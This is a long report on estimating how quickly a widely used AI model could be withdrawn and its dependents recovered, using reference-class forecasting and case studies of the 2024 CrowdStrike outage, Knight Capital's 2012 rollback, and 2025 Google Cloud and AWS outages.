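# Estimating how long it would take to undo an AI deployment, from software rollbacks and product recalls

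## What reversal time is and how precedents are used to estimate it

Reversal time is the time from the decision to undo a deployment until a stated share of its dependents have stopped relying on the product and are working again. A dependent is any machine, program, organisation or person whose work relies on the product. When a carmaker recalls a faulty airbag, the dependents are the cars and the people who drive them. For a large AI model like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, they are the applications, firms and public bodies that send text to the model and act on its output.

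Reversal time matters because harm continues until the deployment is undone. If a supplier needed only an afternoon to remove a dangerous model from every product that uses it, a fault missed at release would be a fairly minor mistake. If removal takes a year, either the fault can do damage for a year, or the supplier cuts everybody off at once and the interruption does the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic risk, points out that an organisation can have both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system, and still find it hard to stop because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, rehearsed handovers and staff who remember how to do the job all make stopping less disruptive.

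British financial regulators already require firms such as banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest or widest disruption they could tolerate, and to show that they can stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). If a bank's reversal time for an AI model exceeds the impact tolerance of the service that uses it, the bank cannot safely lose the model. Shelby complains that firms tend to check their AI systems for accuracy and fairness without asking what would happen if the supplier disappeared.

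### Five stages, and where the clock starts

Undoing a deployment has five stages. First, somebody notices the fault. Second, somebody with authority decides to withdraw the product. Third, the supplier stops serving or distributing it, whatever state its users are in; this is called switch-off. Fourth, the dependents, meaning those who rely on the product, move to a substitute, which may be an earlier version, a rival product or manual work. The fifth stage is the tail, when the last few per cent of dependents move, taking far longer than the rest.

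Reversal time is measured from the decision to reverse, so it excludes the time spent noticing the fault and deciding what to do. This report gives the time to notice separately where the record allows, because it depends on different things and can be much longer than everything that follows. AI makes faults harder to notice. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model at a lender that has begun to attract a new kind of customer. The model scores every application on time and in the right format, and every availability monitor stays green, but the scores become steadily less accurate. A fault like that might run for months and then take three days to reverse, so a total of "months" would mislead anyone planning for either part. The drawback of measuring from the decision is that an organisation that takes six weeks to decide and then acts quickly appears fast.

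Repairing harm already done is separate from reversing the deployment. Replacing a faulty airbag does not heal a driver it has injured, and removing a faulty model does not reverse its loan refusals.

Switch-off can leave much of a reversal undone. When a supplier hosts the product on its own computers, switch-off takes effect everywhere at once. An hour later nothing runs on the model, but no dependent works either unless it has a fallback. When users hold the product, as with a car or a downloaded program, the supplier can stop new copies from going out, but every existing copy carries on as before. The definition needs two conditions because a hosted model fails the "works again" condition after switch-off, while a car with a bad airbag fails the "no longer runs on it" condition.

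For AI, much of the work is moving to the substitute. A replacement model that answers general questions just as well may still refuse different requests or answer in the wrong style, so somebody has to check it on the actual job. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a commercial question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month across six regions. The researchers compared candidate models on correctness, refusals and style, and used a limited set of human judgements to calibrate automatic scoring because people could not read enough answers themselves. In regulated or classified settings, the replacement also needs recertification, a formal approval before anyone may use it.

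Manual work is usually the last substitute planners consider, and staff may have lost the skills for it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which human skill recovers much more slowly after the loss of AI than it eroded during its use, so a society that delegates a task for a decade needs centuries of practice to regain the skill. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured anything like it. Still, it is believable that skill recovers more slowly than it erodes, which is a reason to ask when staff last did the job unaided before writing "revert to manual" in a plan.

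### The curve of unreversed dependents

A single number for reversal time leaves out most of what a planner needs. Suppose 1,000 firms use a product and the supplier decides on day 0 to withdraw it.

| Day | Firms that finish on that day | Firms still unreversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 200 | 90 | 10 |
| 700 | 10 | 0 |

Plotting the last column against time gives the curve of dependents still unreversed. T50, the time by which 50 per cent of dependents have reversed, is 3 days, T90 is 20 days and T99 is 200 days. The average is 34.5 days, but none of the thousand firms took that long to reverse. Reports that this withdrawal took "three days" and "most of a year" could both be true.

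If each unreversed firm does or suffers harm at the same steady rate, total harm is proportional to the area under the curve, which here is 34,500 firm-days. The fastest half of the firms contributes 1,500 of these, about 4 per cent, and the slowest tenth contributes 25,000, about 72 per cent. So a supplier that works only on lowering T50 may barely reduce the total. These shares depend heavily on the assumption of equal harm. The last ten firms might be hobbyists who forgot they had an account, or hospitals that cannot change anything without approval, and counting firms does not distinguish between them.

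The slow cases also tend to be missing from the data. Suppose an investigator visits on day 30. Nine hundred firms have finished, in an average of 10.6 days, and a careless report would give that as the reversal time. The other hundred are censored, meaning the investigator knows only that they will take more than 30 days. Dropping them makes the withdrawal look three times faster than it was. An accurate report on day 30 would give T50 as 3 days, T90 as 20 days, and T99 as more than 30 days. Many real records are cut off like this because officials and journalists stop counting once the withdrawal is no longer news. Another error is to count only the dependents that finished and omit those that gave up, which makes it impossible to calculate shares of the total.

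### Forecasting from a reference class

Nobody has yet had to remove a deeply embedded AI model from a whole economy in an emergency, so any estimate of how long it would take has to draw on other events. The method for doing so, reference class forecasting, comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information about the case at hand, such as a novel's author and plot, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. They imagine the steps of a plan, add up the time for each, and finish late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and their examples included engineers' estimates of how long it would take to repair power stations, a problem much like estimating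 how long it would take to undo an AI deployment.

Part of the explanation is that a plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and some delay can be likely even when each possible cause is unlikely. With ten independent hazards, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Forecasters who work from the inside seldom appreciate how high this combined risk is. The outside approach asks how long such projects usually take instead of listing hazards, since past completion times already include whatever went wrong.

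Kahneman and Tversky's procedure has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly. In symbols, with m for the class average, x for the intuitive estimate and r for predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, a forecast of this kind is

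m + r(x − m).

If comparable withdrawals took 60 days on average, an engineer expects this one to take 10, and such expectations have had a predictability of 0.3, the forecast is 60 + 0.3 × (10 − 60), or 45 days. With a predictability of 0, the forecast would be the 60-day average.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a three-step method for transport projects: choose a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. He also retells Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.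 The 40 per cent matter as much as the eight years, because a forecaster who averaged only the finished curricula would leave them out, which is the same mistake as dropping the unfinished firms on day 30.

When Kahneman and Tversky proposed the outside view, they stated that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments in support of it. In one, new students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers, while a second group, first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20 per cent lower. That experiment tested self-assessment, not project schedules. His stronger argument is the poor record of forecasts made from the inside view. Rail projects had overrun their forecast costs by 44.7 per cent on average, and seventy years of data showed no improvement. He attributes some of this to honest optimism and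 some to promoters who understate costs to win approval. Suppliers have similar motives to misstate how long an AI withdrawal would take, which could bias estimates in either direction. A supplier that wants to reassure a regulator has reason to promise a quick reversal, while one resisting an order to withdraw has reason to call it impossibly slow.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Under Flyvbjerg's figures for the British Department for Transport, planners who accept an even chance of overspending should add 15 per cent to the budget of a road scheme and 40 per cent to that of a rail scheme. Guided buses count as road schemes if they run on wheels and as rail schemes if they run on tracks, so the budget for a £100 million busway becomes £115 million or £140 million depending on its category. *Intuitive Prediction* describes a trade-off between a broad class, with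 many cases that may not resemble the one at hand, and a narrow class, with similar cases but too few of them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls this choice "both art and science" and rates collecting valid data on past projects as the hardest part of the work.

An AI model belongs to several classes of precedent, which give very different estimates of reversal time. If it is treated as faulty software, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the estimate is days. If it is treated as a tool that one large organisation must remove from its own work, as in the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, the estimate is months. If it is treated as a component in millions of products that other people own, as in a car recall, the estimate is years.

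Flyvbjerg concedes two limits that apply here: the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and a suitable reference class is hard to find for a new and unfamiliar technology. His reference class for roads had 172 completed projects, and no comparable set of AI withdrawals exists. However, much of the work in withdrawing an AI system is familiar even if the system is new (finding where it is in use, testing a replacement, getting approval). Kahneman and Tversky also suggest a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different industries are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun. Similarly, the ratio of T90 to T50 may carry over from cars to software better than a number of days does.

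### Reversal in the AI literature

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early paper on how to correct an AI deployment, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. It lists five kinds of correction a developer can make when its pre-release tests have missed a danger. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap the number of requests, users or applications. It can restrict what the model does, for instance by filtering its outputs or withdrawing the option to train it further. It can forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model off from outside tools. Finally, it can shut the model down, which ranges from removing it from the market to deleting it, with a possible ban on re-release until independent reviewers approve.

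The milder corrections affect reversal time because they let a supplier remove dependents in order of risk. For example, a hospital on an approved list can keep the model for some weeks while it switches to another system, even though everyone else loses access immediately. O'Brien and colleagues also want suppliers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand. But they point out that a supplier may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the fault, which would remove the most convenient substitute.

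Developers have several reasons to avoid withdrawing a model. Withdrawal breaks customers' applications, which hurts the developer's reputation and revenue and may breach contracts. The developer may also lose business to less cautious rivals, and openly released models may soon reach the same capability anyway. This reluctance should grow as more users adopt a model for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that few users depended on either by then. Their framework covers only models that the developer still controls through an interface. They regard most of these corrections as unenforceable for a model whose files anyone can download. They do not estimate how long users who depend on a model would take to recover from a shutdown.

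Later work has mostly not filled that gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to shut a model down without major disruption to the services that depend on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer corrects a deployment within one month of seeing risk rise. A footnote calls the month "an arbitrary stand-in", and the month covers only the developer's own changes, not its customers' recovery. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's safety policy lists full market removal "as a last resort", and called for more detail on what would trigger the removal and how it would proceed. No published work appears to give a figure for the reversal time of a widely used AI model after an emergency withdrawal.

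Some papers report how long planned model replacements took. *Prompt Migration* (2025) says that the software firm Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model and a couple of weeks for later ones. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) has by far the largest sample. Kim searched GitHub, the main public store of program code, for changes that moved an application off a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared the date of each change with the shutdown date. An estimated 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown, although the suppliers had usually given months of notice. The median move came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late moves, 9 per cent were made within a week of the shutdown, 27 per cent within a month and 55 per cent within three months. The edits were mostly tiny. Applications that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of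 six added lines, compared with nearly 700 for those that had trained their own variant.

Kim's curve shows slow migration, and it is hard to say whether migration would be faster or slower in an emergency. People would hurry more if the model were dangerous, and some of the projects in his sample were probably not in active use. But people would also have no notice, and perhaps no approved successor from the same supplier, which is where most of the applications in his sample went. Kim also notes that projects that never migrated are under-represented. The 55 per cent at three months is therefore a share of the fixes that happened, and it overstates the share of all broken applications that had been fixed by then.

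Censoring affects Kim's most encouraging result. OpenAI gave a full year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, and only 13 per cent of moves away from it came after shutdown. For three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, the share was 86 to 98 per cent. But the Assistants API closed on 26 August 2026 and Kim's data end in September, so late moves had only about a month to appear. If they arrive at the pace of his whole sample, roughly a quarter of them had appeared by then, and the final late share would be nearer 36 per cent. Long notice would still have helped a great deal, but an emergency withdrawal comes without notice.

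## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software, crashing Windows machines at airlines, hospitals and many other organisations. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but some customers were still repairing computers ten days later.

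In several ways, the faulty update should have been easy to reverse. The fault was obvious, everyone wanted it gone, and the replacement was a corrected version of the same small file, so customers didn't have to choose and test a rival product. The hard part was getting the corrected file onto computers that kept crashing.

### Falcon and the faulty file

The Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each protected computer, monitors other programs, and blocks activity that looks like an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies run code there. Kernel code can monitor events across the whole system, such as a program starting or a file being deleted. It can load early, before malware that tries to start first, and it can sometimes process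 heavy network traffic faster. It is also harder for an attacker with administrator rights to disable. But kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". If a word processor fails, Windows closes it and other programs keep running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon sensor program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everybody, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions it sent out channel files, which contain data about the patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. These go out several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), because attackers keep changing their methods. In July 2024 CrowdStrike did not stage the release of channel files and customers could not delay them, so even a customer that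 stayed two versions behind on the program received the newest channel files immediately.

The fault was a mismatch between the program and one of these files, Channel File 291. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a sensor feature that examines named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that collected them supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch went unnoticed for months. A pattern could contain a wildcard for any input, which meant that the sensor accepted every value and never had to read that input. CrowdStrike's tests all had a wildcard in the 21st position, and so did the four patterns it released in March and April.

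On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st position. Its checking software approved the pattern because that software was also designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. On each computer, the sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, reached memory it was not allowed to read, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the same mismatch the other way round, saying that the sensor expected 20 inputs and the update provided 21.

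The faulty code had been on customers' computers since 28 February, 142 days before it did any harm, and those 142 days don't count towards reversal time.

### Why the rollback did not reach crashed machines

| Date in 2024 | Event | Time since rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file | |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike replaces it with a corrected version | 0 |
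| 24 July, 5 pm Pacific time | Over 97% of Windows sensors are online | 5 days 19 hours |
| 29 July, 5 pm Pacific time | About 99% of Windows sensors are online | 10 days 19 hours |

The first two times come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and the two percentages from its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). CrowdStrike has not published when it decided to withdraw the file, but it must have done so within the 78 minutes, so counting from 05:27 makes almost no difference. Getting back to 99 per cent took about 200 times as long as the rollback.

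The rollback worked perfectly for computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes, since they never received the faulty file. It also worked for computers that were still running and could download the correction. A computer that had already crashed was usually caught in a loop:

1. The computer starts and loads Falcon's kernel driver early in the process.
2. Falcon reads the faulty file, which is still on the disk.
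3. Some program uses a named pipe, Falcon checks it against the new pattern, and Windows crashes.
4. The computer restarts and crashes again before it can connect to CrowdStrike and download the corrected file.

Some computers recovered after a restart. CrowdStrike recommended trying this first, preferably with a network cable, because a wired computer gets online considerably faster than one on Wi-Fi and so is more likely to download the corrected file before it crashes again.

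Otherwise a person had to repair the computer. They could start it in safe mode, in which Windows loads only essential components, or from separate recovery media such as a USB stick. They then deleted the file in Falcon's folder whose name began with "C-00000291" and restarted normally. An organisation with thousands of crashed computers had to repeat this on each one, often in different buildings or in employees' homes.

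Disk encryption slowed repairs. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts a disk so that a thief cannot read it. Because a thief might also start the computer from a USB stick, BitLocker often required repairers who did so to type in a long recovery key. CrowdStrike published separate manuals for retrieving these keys from the systems where companies store them, and another for companies that could not find them. A company that kept its keys on a crashed Windows server would have had to repair that server first.

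Virtual servers in a cloud provider's data centre have no USB socket, so CrowdStrike suggested detaching the server's virtual disk, attaching it to a healthy server, deleting the file there and moving the disk back. Customers could instead restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, but they would lose any data saved since. A company that controls all its own servers can often roll them all back remotely, but CrowdStrike's customers owned the crashed machines, and each customer had to organise its own repairs.

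### The recovery tools

By 21 July Microsoft had released a tool that automated the manual steps, and it issued an improved version the next day. An administrator used the tool to prepare a USB stick, then started the crashed computer from the stick. The tool offered two methods (Microsoft, 2024). The recommended method ran a cut-down version of Windows from the stick and deleted the file automatically. It needed no administrator password, but an encrypted disk might still require the BitLocker key. The other method started the computer in safe mode, which could avoid the need for the key but required somebody with an administrator account on that machine.

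Because some organisations block USB ports for security, Microsoft also let administrators start crashed computers from a server on the local network. The computers had to be on the same part of the network as the server, and a wired connection was preferable. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) suggests wiping the computer and reinstalling Windows if these methods fail.

All these methods reduced the work per computer, but somebody still had to attend to each one. CrowdStrike's automated method could avoid that. On 23 July, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to a list of known bad files in its cloud service, so that a crashed computer with a strong network connection could recover by itself after a restart. CrowdStrike turned this on for its ordinary American and European customers, but customers on its government clouds had to request it.

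TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) reported that George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, partly credited automatic recovery for the progress made by 25 July. That is plausible, but neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft has published daily repair counts from before and after the tools' release. Both of CrowdStrike's published percentages also date from after that release, so the time the tools saved can't be calculated.

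### Testing the 97 per cent figure

CrowdStrike's figure of "over 97 per cent of Windows sensors online" compares the number of sensors connected to its service with the number before the update. That earlier number includes computers that never crashed, so the figure is not the share of crashed computers that had been repaired. Many computers probably never crashed, since the faulty file went out shortly after midnight on the American east coast, when a lot of office computers were off.

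If a share *c* of all sensors crashed, a share *m* is still missing, and every missing sensor is on a crashed computer, then the share of crashed computers still unrepaired is *m*/*c*. On 24 July, 3 per cent of sensors were missing. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. If a quarter of sensors had crashed, 12 per cent of the crashed computers were still down, or roughly 1 million. If half had crashed, 6 per cent were still down, or roughly 500,000.

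The number of connected sensors also normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the true shortfall could have been from 2 to 4 per cent on 24 July and from 0 to 2 per cent on 29 July. This table shows the effect, with the range in brackets.

| Share of sensors that crashed | Crashed computers unrepaired on 24 July | Crashed computers unrepaired on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% (20–40%) | 10% (0–20%) |
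| 25% | 12% (8–16%) | 4% (0–8%) |
| 50% | 6% (4–8%) | 2% (0–4%) |

CrowdStrike has not published the share of computers that crashed, so nobody outside the company can say which row is right. If half crashed, T90 for those computers came before the evening of 24 July. If a quarter crashed, T90 probably came between 24 and 29 July. T99 is unknown in either case, because the 1 per cent still missing on 29 July is no larger than the normal weekly variation. This outage therefore can't be cited as a case where T99 was ten days.

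The count can also understate or overstate an individual customer's recovery. A company that replaced a broken computer, or removed Falcon from it, may have been working normally while CrowdStrike counted its sensor as missing. An online sensor shows that a computer starts, but the organisation using it may still be unable to work normally, as happened at Delta Air Lines.

### Delta and the other airlines

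Delta, United and American all had to recover from the same faulty file. Delta cancelled 32 per cent of its flights on Friday 19 July and 36 per cent on Sunday, according to CIO Dive, citing the tracking service FlightAware. On Monday Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Webster (2024), in *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta*, reported that Delta returned to normal only on Thursday 25 July, four full days after most other big carriers had nearly recovered. By then it had cancelled more than 7,000 flights, and it later put the cost at about $500 million. Southwest and Alaska had few cancellations, but KQED points out that they did not use CrowdStrike, so their results don't show how fast an affected airline could recover.

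Delta blamed the amount of repair work, saying that about 60 per cent of its most important applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows and that staff had to repair each affected system by hand. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, cited 40,000 servers (NBC Connecticut), while a letter from its lawyer cited 37,000 computers (Fortune, 2024). Bastian also said that a crew-tracking tool could not process the huge number of changes that followed the shutdown. The outage fell on the busiest weekend of the summer, with over 90 per cent of seats sold, so Delta had few spare seats for rebooking passengers.

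CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that Delta had turned down an offer of on-site help. Delta's lawyer said the offer came four days into the crisis, when Delta had already restored most of its critical systems (Skift, 2024). If Delta's date is right, the refusal explains very little of Delta's slower recovery, because the other airlines had already recovered by then.

Microsoft's lawyer argued that Delta had failed to modernise its technology. He also claimed, in a letter quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that the crew-tracking system ran on technology from IBM and other suppliers, not on Windows. This claim and Delta's account could both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, because the system could have kept running throughout the outage and still failed to cope with thousands of changes arriving from the systems around it.

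That kind of backlog is hard to clear because a cancelled flight leaves pilots, cabin crew and an aircraft in the wrong places. The airline may then have to cancel later flights, which displaces more people. Kathleen Bangs, a former airline pilot who works for FlightAware, told Webster that Delta pilots were in position and ready to fly but could not get into the scheduling system or were not recognised by it. Southwest had a similar breakdown after winter storms in December 2022. It cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in a little over a week, while competitors hit by the same storms recovered quickly.

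The crew-scheduling backlog is the most convincing of these explanations. The Southwest case shows that a backlog can keep an airline from flying for days without any faulty update. This explanation also fits what Delta's chief information officer told staff, which was that everything except the critical crew-scheduling system was running. Manual repair must have delayed Delta too, but other airlines also had computers to repair. Without knowing how many, it is hard to say whether Delta's task was unusually large. Much of the evidence comes from companies arguing over who should pay, so none of their accounts is neutral.

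Delta therefore had at least two reversal times, about six days for its flights and less for most of its computers. CrowdStrike's percentages measure only computers, so they understate how long the disruption lasted if other customers had similar backlogs.

### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike repaired the specific fault within weeks. The sensor now checks the length of its input list before reading from it, and the checking software rejects patterns that refer to a missing input. The company also began releasing channel files in stages. A new file goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits at each stage to check for crashes and other problems, and can roll the file back.

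Customers can now choose when they receive the files. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* lists three settings: early access, general availability in phases (the default), and a complete pause. Pausing protects against a bad update, but the sensor gradually becomes less effective against new attacks. Phased release has a milder form of the same drawback, because the last group to receive a file waits longest for its protection.

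Staged release reduces the number of computers that need repair, but it does not make each repair faster. If CrowdStrike had stopped the July release after sending the file to a random 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed, about 85,000 machines would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. Somebody would still have had to visit most of them. Staging also works only if the fault appears during the waiting period. It would have caught this fault within minutes, but it could easily miss one as gradual as the fault in Shelby's credit-scoring model.

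Microsoft's changes deal with updates that fail anyway. Shortly after the outage, Microsoft recommended that security products keep only a small data-collecting component in the kernel and do the rest, including reading content files, in ordinary programs that Windows can restart. If Falcon had worked this way, the bad file would probably have crashed only the part of Falcon that read it. Windows would have kept running, and the computer could have downloaded the correction without anyone having to repair it by hand.

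Progress on this depends on Microsoft and its competitors working together. SecurityWeek reported that a meeting of security vendors in September 2024 discussed releasing updates gradually and being able to pause or reverse them. Microsoft now works with security vendors to define and follow common practices for safe deployment, and in June 2025 it published a post on its Windows Resiliency Initiative. Moving security software out of the kernel is a larger job. In August 2024 CrowdStrike wrote that "significant work remains" before Windows could support a robust security product that did not rely on a kernel driver for at least some of its functions. In answers last updated that October, it said it knew of no plans by Microsoft to remove security companies' kernel access.

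## Rolling back centrally run systems: Knight Capital, Google Cloud and AWS

CrowdStrike's correction could not reach machines that had already crashed, so their owners had to repair them. Three incidents suggest that recovery can be slow even when the operator controls every affected server and doesn't have that problem. In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, and its attempted rollback made the fault worse. In June 2025 Google Cloud applied an emergency switch within 40 minutes, but its last product recovered almost seven hours after that. In October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing from its data centres, repaired its original fault in a little over two and a half hours, then needed another 26 hours to bring back the last affected databases.

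### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that reconstructs what went wrong.

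The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg sent out pieces of an order until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. This did no harm while Power Peg was inactive. But the new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" therefore activated the new code on servers that had it and Power Peg on servers that did not.

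Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

| Eastern time, 1 August 2012 | Event | Minutes from market opening |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | Automatic e-mails start to report the error "Power Peg disabled" | −89 |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server sends out unwanted orders | 0 |
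| Not recorded | Knight removes the new code from the other seven servers | Between 0 and 45 |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders | About 45 |

Knight's systems sent 97 of those e-mails before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically stopped trading when it was exceeded. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

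In one of their attempts, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that had it, presumably because it was the latest change. Those seven had been processing orders correctly. But customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

The rollback had returned the seven servers to their July state, which had been safe only because no orders carried the flag then. An earlier version is safe to restore only if it still works under present conditions, including the data and requests it will receive. Knight could have copied the new code to the eighth server, or removed it from the others after blocking flagged orders, but either fix required knowing the cause. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, and the SEC concluded that its technicians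 had needed clear guidance on when to do that.

The router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. The SEC's order does not separate the losses before and after the failed rollback, so the cost of the failed rollback is unknown. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

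### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own instance of Service Control with its own database, but Google copies quota policy changes to every region within seconds. This arrangement let one bad record cause a worldwide outage, according to Google's full incident report, which the ticketing-software company Ventrata reproduced for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

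On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The code would crash if it read a blank field in a certain kind of policy, but no such policy existed yet, so the release appeared to go well. Two weeks later an automated update created one with blank fields. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

| Pacific time, 12 June 2025 | Event | Minutes from start |
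|---|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The faulty policy enters the database | 0 |
| About 10:47 | Engineers start to investigate | 2 |
| About 10:55 | They have found the cause and are preparing the emergency switch | 10 |
| About 11:10 | The switch is ready | 25 |
| About 11:25 | The switch is in place everywhere | 40 |
| 12:48 | Every region except us-central1 has recovered | 123 |
| 13:49 | us-central1 has recovered | 184 |
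| 17:10 | Dataflow, a data-processing service, has recovered | 385 |
| 18:18 | Vertex AI Online Prediction, which serves AI models, has recovered | 453 |

The two regional recovery times come from Google's status page (2025). The last two times come from Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), an archive of Google's updates during the outage.

Google's engineers had shipped the new check with a "red button", a switch that turned off only that part of the program. It worked, so they didn't have to check whether an older version of Service Control would be compatible with the current data. Using the switch still took about 30 minutes after they knew the cause, half to prepare it and half to roll it out.

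The large region us-central1 took an hour longer to recover than the rest because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read from. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and send some of the reads to other databases.

A worked example in Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* shows why this kind of overload is hard to recover from. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because most of the servers will already be down or restarting. If only a tenth are healthy, they can handle about 1,000 requests a second in total. Any more would crash them and each server that comes back. The operator has to turn away about nine-tenths of the normal traffic and let it back in gradually.

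Google's customers recovered later than its infrastructure. Ventrata announced that its services had fully recovered at 14:45 Pacific time, about an hour after Google's official end of the incident. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that the software development platform was still working through a queue of delayed jobs after every Google region but one had recovered. Customers also waited about an hour for Google's first public notice, because the outage had taken down the system that publishes them.

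### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

The AWS incident started in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DynamoDB has many servers and their addresses change constantly, so AWS automates the updates. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of a second program, the updater, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the updaters collided:

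1. The first updater confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second updater applied a much newer plan.
3. The first updater finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second updater deleted old plans as part of a routine clean-up, including the one that had just come into use. This left the main address with no servers behind it.

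The automation had in effect accidentally rolled back to an old plan, which another part of the system treated as obsolete and deleted. With the active plan gone, the updaters could not apply a new one, and engineers had to restore the records by hand.

| Pacific time, October 2025 | Event | Minutes from start |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty | 0 |
| 20 October, 00:38 | Engineers identify the cause | 50 |
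| 02:25 | They have restored the records | 157 |
| 04:14 | They limit incoming work and start restarting EC2's management servers | 266 |
| 05:28 | New virtual servers start to launch again, many without a network connection | 340 |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed | 648 |
| 13:50 | EC2 works normally | 842 |
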